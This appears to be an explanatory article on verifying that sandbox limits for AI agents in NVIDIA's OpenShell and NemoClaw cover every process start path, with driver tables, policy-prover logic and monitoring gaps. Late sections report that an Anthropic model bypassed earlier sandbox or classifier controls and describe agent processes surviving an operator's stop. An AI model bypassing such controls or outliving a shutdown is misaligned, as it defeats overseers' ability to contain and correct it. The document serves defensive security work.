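The other entries are NVIDIA's statements, which an operator should treat as expectations to test. They also don't distinguish between drivers, so a single statement that OpenShell enforces capability limits on connect shells corresponds to four cells in the full table.

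Some limits belong to the driver, and for these NVIDIA's driver guide of June 2026 and mjamiv's merged change give separate answers:

| Driver | An operator's processor and memory figures for a sandbox | Limit on the number of processes |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Runtime limits | 2,048 for the container by default |
| Podman | Runtime limits | 2,048 for the container by default |
| Kubernetes | Both a reservation and a limit | The cluster's own limits |
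| Virtual machine | The driver accepts them but ignores them | Not documented |

The virtual machine driver has its own processor and memory settings in the gateway's configuration. So if it ignores the figures set for a sandbox, the sandbox still has an allocation, but it may not be the one the operator asked for.

### Listing start paths and owners

An operator can use the architecture to start the list of start paths. In NVIDIA's description of the spring 2026 design, the supervisor launches the agent and keeps connections available for connect, exec and file transfer requests. The code change that mjamiv proposed covered the same four paths, which is some evidence that the list is right for OpenShell.

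Other parts of the stack can also start processes. NemoClaw starts a root controller to restart the agent's gateway, and an administrator can start a process through Docker without involving OpenShell. Helpers on the host also need rows if the operator intends a limit to cover them. It also helps to measure once after OpenShell's gateway restarts, because the virtual machine driver then restarts existing sandboxes from saved records, which is a different sequence from creating a new one.

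Each limit then needs an owner, and often two, because one party chooses the value and another applies it. For open files, NemoClaw's developers chose a limit of 65,536 and their startup script applies it to the agent, while the container software supplies the limit for a connect shell. NVIDIA makes OpenShell's supervisor responsible for file policy, privilege reduction and network control, and leaves container runtimes and schedulers to the platforms that provide them. With both owners written down for each column, the operator knows whom to ask when a cell fails.

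### Reading the limits from inside a process

The operator next starts a process through each path and reads that process's own limits. It has to be the right process. In issue 803, the testers read a label on process 1, to which OpenShell never applied Landlock. Linux publishes status files for every process, and for its control group, that answer part of the question:

| Limit | What the kernel reports | What it does not report |
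|---|---|---|
| Open files and processes per user | The soft and hard values for this process | Whether another limit will stop the process sooner |
| Capabilities | The current sets and the bounding set | Whether another control blocks an operation that a capability allows |
| No-new-privileges flag | Whether it is on | Whether other processes of the same user have it |
| Seccomp | Whether a filter is active and, on recent kernels, how many | Which system calls the filters block |
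| Group limits | The group's limit and current use | Stricter limits on parent groups that the container cannot see |
| Network | Which network namespace the process is in | Which addresses it can reach |
| Landlock | Nothing | Whether any rules apply |

The reported number is enough to confirm an open-file cap, so there is no need to test it by exhausting the machine's files. The report also shows whether a process has a seccomp filter, but a filter that blocks one harmless call looks the same as one that blocks thirty dangerous ones.

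For a process in a user namespace, the operator has to check the user ID from the host. On Kubernetes, OpenShell's installation package leaves AppArmor unconfined by default so that AppArmor does not stop the supervisor from preparing the network namespace. An "unconfined" label is therefore expected there.

### Attempting something forbidden

Landlock and network rules need a practical test, in which the process attempts something the policy forbids. The attempt should be harmless if it succeeds, and only the limit being tested should be able to stop it. For file rules, a good model is johntmyers's test, which used an unlisted directory that the sandbox user owned. For network rules, the process could try to contact a server that the operator runs but the policy does not list.

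The process should also attempt something similar that the policy allows, such as connecting to a permitted address. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the failure to reach a forbidden address is no evidence that the policy works. OpenShell logs denied requests, so the operator can confirm that the proxy refused the connection.

NVIDIA's hardening page points to a script in NemoClaw's test suite that checks Landlock enforcement in a running sandbox. The page does not specify which start path the script uses. An operator would need to know this to record a pass in the right cell.

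### When to measure again

Coverage test results go out of date when the sandbox software changes. NVIDIA lists "new isolation primitives" among the changes in OpenShell 0.1.x, so a coverage table based on the spring design may be wrong for that version. Existing sandboxes keep their old images after a NemoClaw update, so the operator has to test both old and new sandboxes.

The record should include the OpenShell and NemoClaw versions, because a user can upgrade OpenShell without upgrading NemoClaw. It should also name the driver. If nobody has chosen one, OpenShell's gateway looks for Kubernetes, then Podman, then Docker. Installing Podman on a Docker host could therefore switch the gateway to Podman the next time it starts, and the Docker results would no longer apply.

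Some cells can change without an upgrade, because an operator can change network policy while the sandbox is running. According to NVIDIA, if an operator approves an address that the agent requested, the approval lasts through restarts until someone destroys the sandbox. The policy on the gateway may also differ from the policy in force, because a supervisor that cannot fetch an update keeps using the last version that worked.

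### Skipped tests

If a test run ends with 90 passes, no failures and six skips, the six skipped cells in the coverage table are unknown, even though many build systems treat the run as a success.

Skipped tests are more suspicious than results missing by chance, because the condition that causes a skip can also cause the failure the test is meant to detect, as with alangou's capability test under Podman. On supported platforms, a missing prerequisite should fail the test run so that someone has to investigate.

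A failed test can also leave a cell unknown. When mjamiv ran the Podman driver's tests, three existing ones failed because the test environment did not let them set up a socket. Marking any limit those tests examined as "not enforced" would therefore have been wrong.

### What each method proves

Run-time tests fill the table directly, but they are slow compared with tests of the code, and each one covers very little. Other methods answer related questions:

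| Method | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test of the shared code | The tested start paths call the function that applies the limit | Whether the function works on a particular platform |
| Run-time test | One process had the limit on one machine at one time | Other start paths, platforms and versions |
| Formal policy check | No action in the model goes beyond what the operator permits | Whether the policy reaches every process |
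| Attestation | The machine started with the expected software | Which limits each process has |
| Continuous monitoring | The monitor found no violation in the activity it covers | Other activity, and harm that happens before an alert |

Unit tests are lightweight enough to run on every code change. alangou's test for SSH sessions would fail if a developer accidentally removed the call to the shared function, but it would still pass if someone added a new start path that it does not cover.

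### OpenShell's policy prover

OpenShell's policy prover checks a policy without starting a sandbox. In April 2026, *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026) proposed a version that checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write to a service that the policy is meant to make read-only.

The prover translates the policy into logical constraints. It adds descriptions of nine programs, such as git and curl, and of what credentials permit. Z3, a constraint solver, then searches for an action that the policy allows but its author would not want. For example, a policy meant to give read-only access to a service may let a program use a connection that OpenShell's proxy does not inspect. If the program can write over that connection and its credential permits writing, it can write to the service anyway.

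In June, *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a draft from OpenShell's repository, described an experiment with a broader check. A security team approves a maximum policy, and the prover compares each proposed policy with it:

```
exists x: candidate_allows(x) AND NOT maximum_allows(x)
```

Here x is an action with six variables: the program, host, port, layer, method and path. The layer distinguishes rules for a whole connection from rules for individual requests. Suppose the maximum policy lets curl read from one host, and an agent proposes a policy that also lets curl write there. Z3 would find a write request that satisfies the formula, and OpenShell could reject the proposal and cite that request as the reason. If no action satisfies the formula, the proposed policy stays within the maximum for every action the model can represent.

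By November, NVIDIA described this kind of check as part of OpenShell, including for access that service providers add to a policy.

Unlike testing, a proof covers hosts and paths nobody thought to try. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) makes this argument for a similar tool, also based on Z3, that checks rules in Google's Common Expression Language. An AI agent might write a policy that passes every existing test and still fails badly on other inputs, so Google recommends using both tests and proofs.

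The six variables do not include the start path, so if the agent and a connect shell both use curl to make the same request, the formula counts the two requests as one action. The formula also assumes that policies are enforced, so it cannot show that OpenShell's policy is enforced on one process but not the other. The variables do not include open files either, so even a perfect result would not close NemoClaw's gap.

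What a proof shows also depends on the question it answers. *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations*, published by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification shows that a policy does what its author intended. Validation means deciding whether the author intended the right thing, which still takes testing and review. A coverage table separately shows whether the policy is in force for each process.

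### Attestation and monitoring

Attestation can let run-time test results apply to more than one machine. If an operator fills in the table on one machine, and another machine proves that it started with the same software, as Airlock's can, the results are likely to carry over for any limit that depends only on that software. They may not carry over for a limit that depends on something the attestation doesn't measure, such as a default in the host's container software.

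Monitoring can find changes that happen between tests. OpenShell's startup report on Landlock rules is a simple form of monitoring, because an operator can compare its counts from one start to the next. But monitoring has coverage gaps too. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most of the remaining ways its staff use frontier agents internally. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An employee starting an agent outside the usual tools creates much the same problem as an infrastructure service starting a process outside the usual tree.

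### Two unevaluated controls at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it used either some form of sandboxing or classifiers that block risky actions for its most autonomous internal uses of AI. It had not evaluated either control against the risk pathways, or routes to serious harm, that it defined in the same document. Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two controls, because the model had bypassed earlier versions to perform harmless actions. Anthropic still believed that the controls slightly reduced the risk.

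*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) includes the missing evaluation in its description of a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. The description is based on public documents, mainly from AI companies, and not on tests of any sandbox. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic had not evaluated in April, but it does not show that the controls failed.

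Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from safety engineering to this generic company. They used the first to look for missing pieces in the published plan, such as a control with no owner. They used the second to model who controls what and how each control action could go wrong. They used the third to examine how safeguards could weaken through ordinary work even if no part fails.

They found about 50 issues with the first method. Public documents described sandboxes and monitors in some detail but did not name who maintains the policies behind them or who can pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider cannot check. In a coverage table, this would be a limit with a known mechanism but nobody known to be responsible for its figures.

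In one scenario from the second method, an operator stops an agent, but processes it started keep running. This suggests an extra column for stopping the sandbox. That control has to reach every process, including side entries, and an operator can test it like the others.

The third method revealed a reason to repeat measurements even when the sandbox software has not changed. Exceptions to the rules accumulate over months, and a company can replace a model overnight while still using monitors suited to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track the number and age of sandbox exceptions, publish summaries, and share the details confidentially with auditors.

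These scenarios are possible, but the study does not establish how common they are. The third method normally relies on watching people work, which Carlucci and colleagues could not do. They treated sandboxing as one part of a much larger system and did not examine how individual processes start. They also used language models to generate and group many of the scenarios, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what they considered. Other analysts could reasonably produce a different list.

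### Start paths that nobody listed

A coverage table is only as complete as its list of start paths, and no operator can prove that the list is complete. If OpenShell had a fifth path that nobody had noticed, 24 cells would be missing, and the other 96 could still all be marked "enforced". Architecture documents describe only the paths that designers intended, and reviewers find only the ones they recognize. Saltzer and Schroeder described this difficulty with negative requirements, and more testing of the listed paths does not solve it.

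A boundary around the whole sandbox makes coverage easier to check. A virtual machine's memory allocation applies to everything inside it, so an operator does not need to know how each process started. The operator instead lists the ways across the boundary, which are usually fewer than the ways to start a process. Airlock's workload, for example, has two channels to the outside. As of June 2026, OpenShell's virtual machine driver added host firewall rules that blocked unsolicited incoming connections and let the machine reach only the gateway's port on the host. NVIDIA still relied mainly on the supervisor inside the machine to control outgoing traffic.

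Routes across a boundary can also be hard to recognize. An operator must turn on a setting before OpenShell will share a host directory with a Docker or Podman sandbox, because NVIDIA warns that such sharing can negate the sandbox's file policy. Some Docker volumes look ordinary but point to a host directory, and OpenShell requires the same setting for those.

A boundary can readily enforce two of the six limits in the 96-cell table: the number of processes and network access. A process started inside the boundary through an unlisted path would still be subject to both. Airlock also limits file access at the boundary by serving the workload's files from outside it. Open-file caps, capabilities and system call filters remain attached to individual processes, so the list of start paths still matters for those three.

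Monitoring can help complete the list of start paths. If a process is in the sandbox's cgroup but its ancestry doesn't lead to any known start path, the list is probably missing one. Periodic checks can miss short-lived processes, and checking the cgroup can't reveal processes that never joined it, such as helpers on the host. The operator has to find those helpers by examining which services the sandbox can contact.
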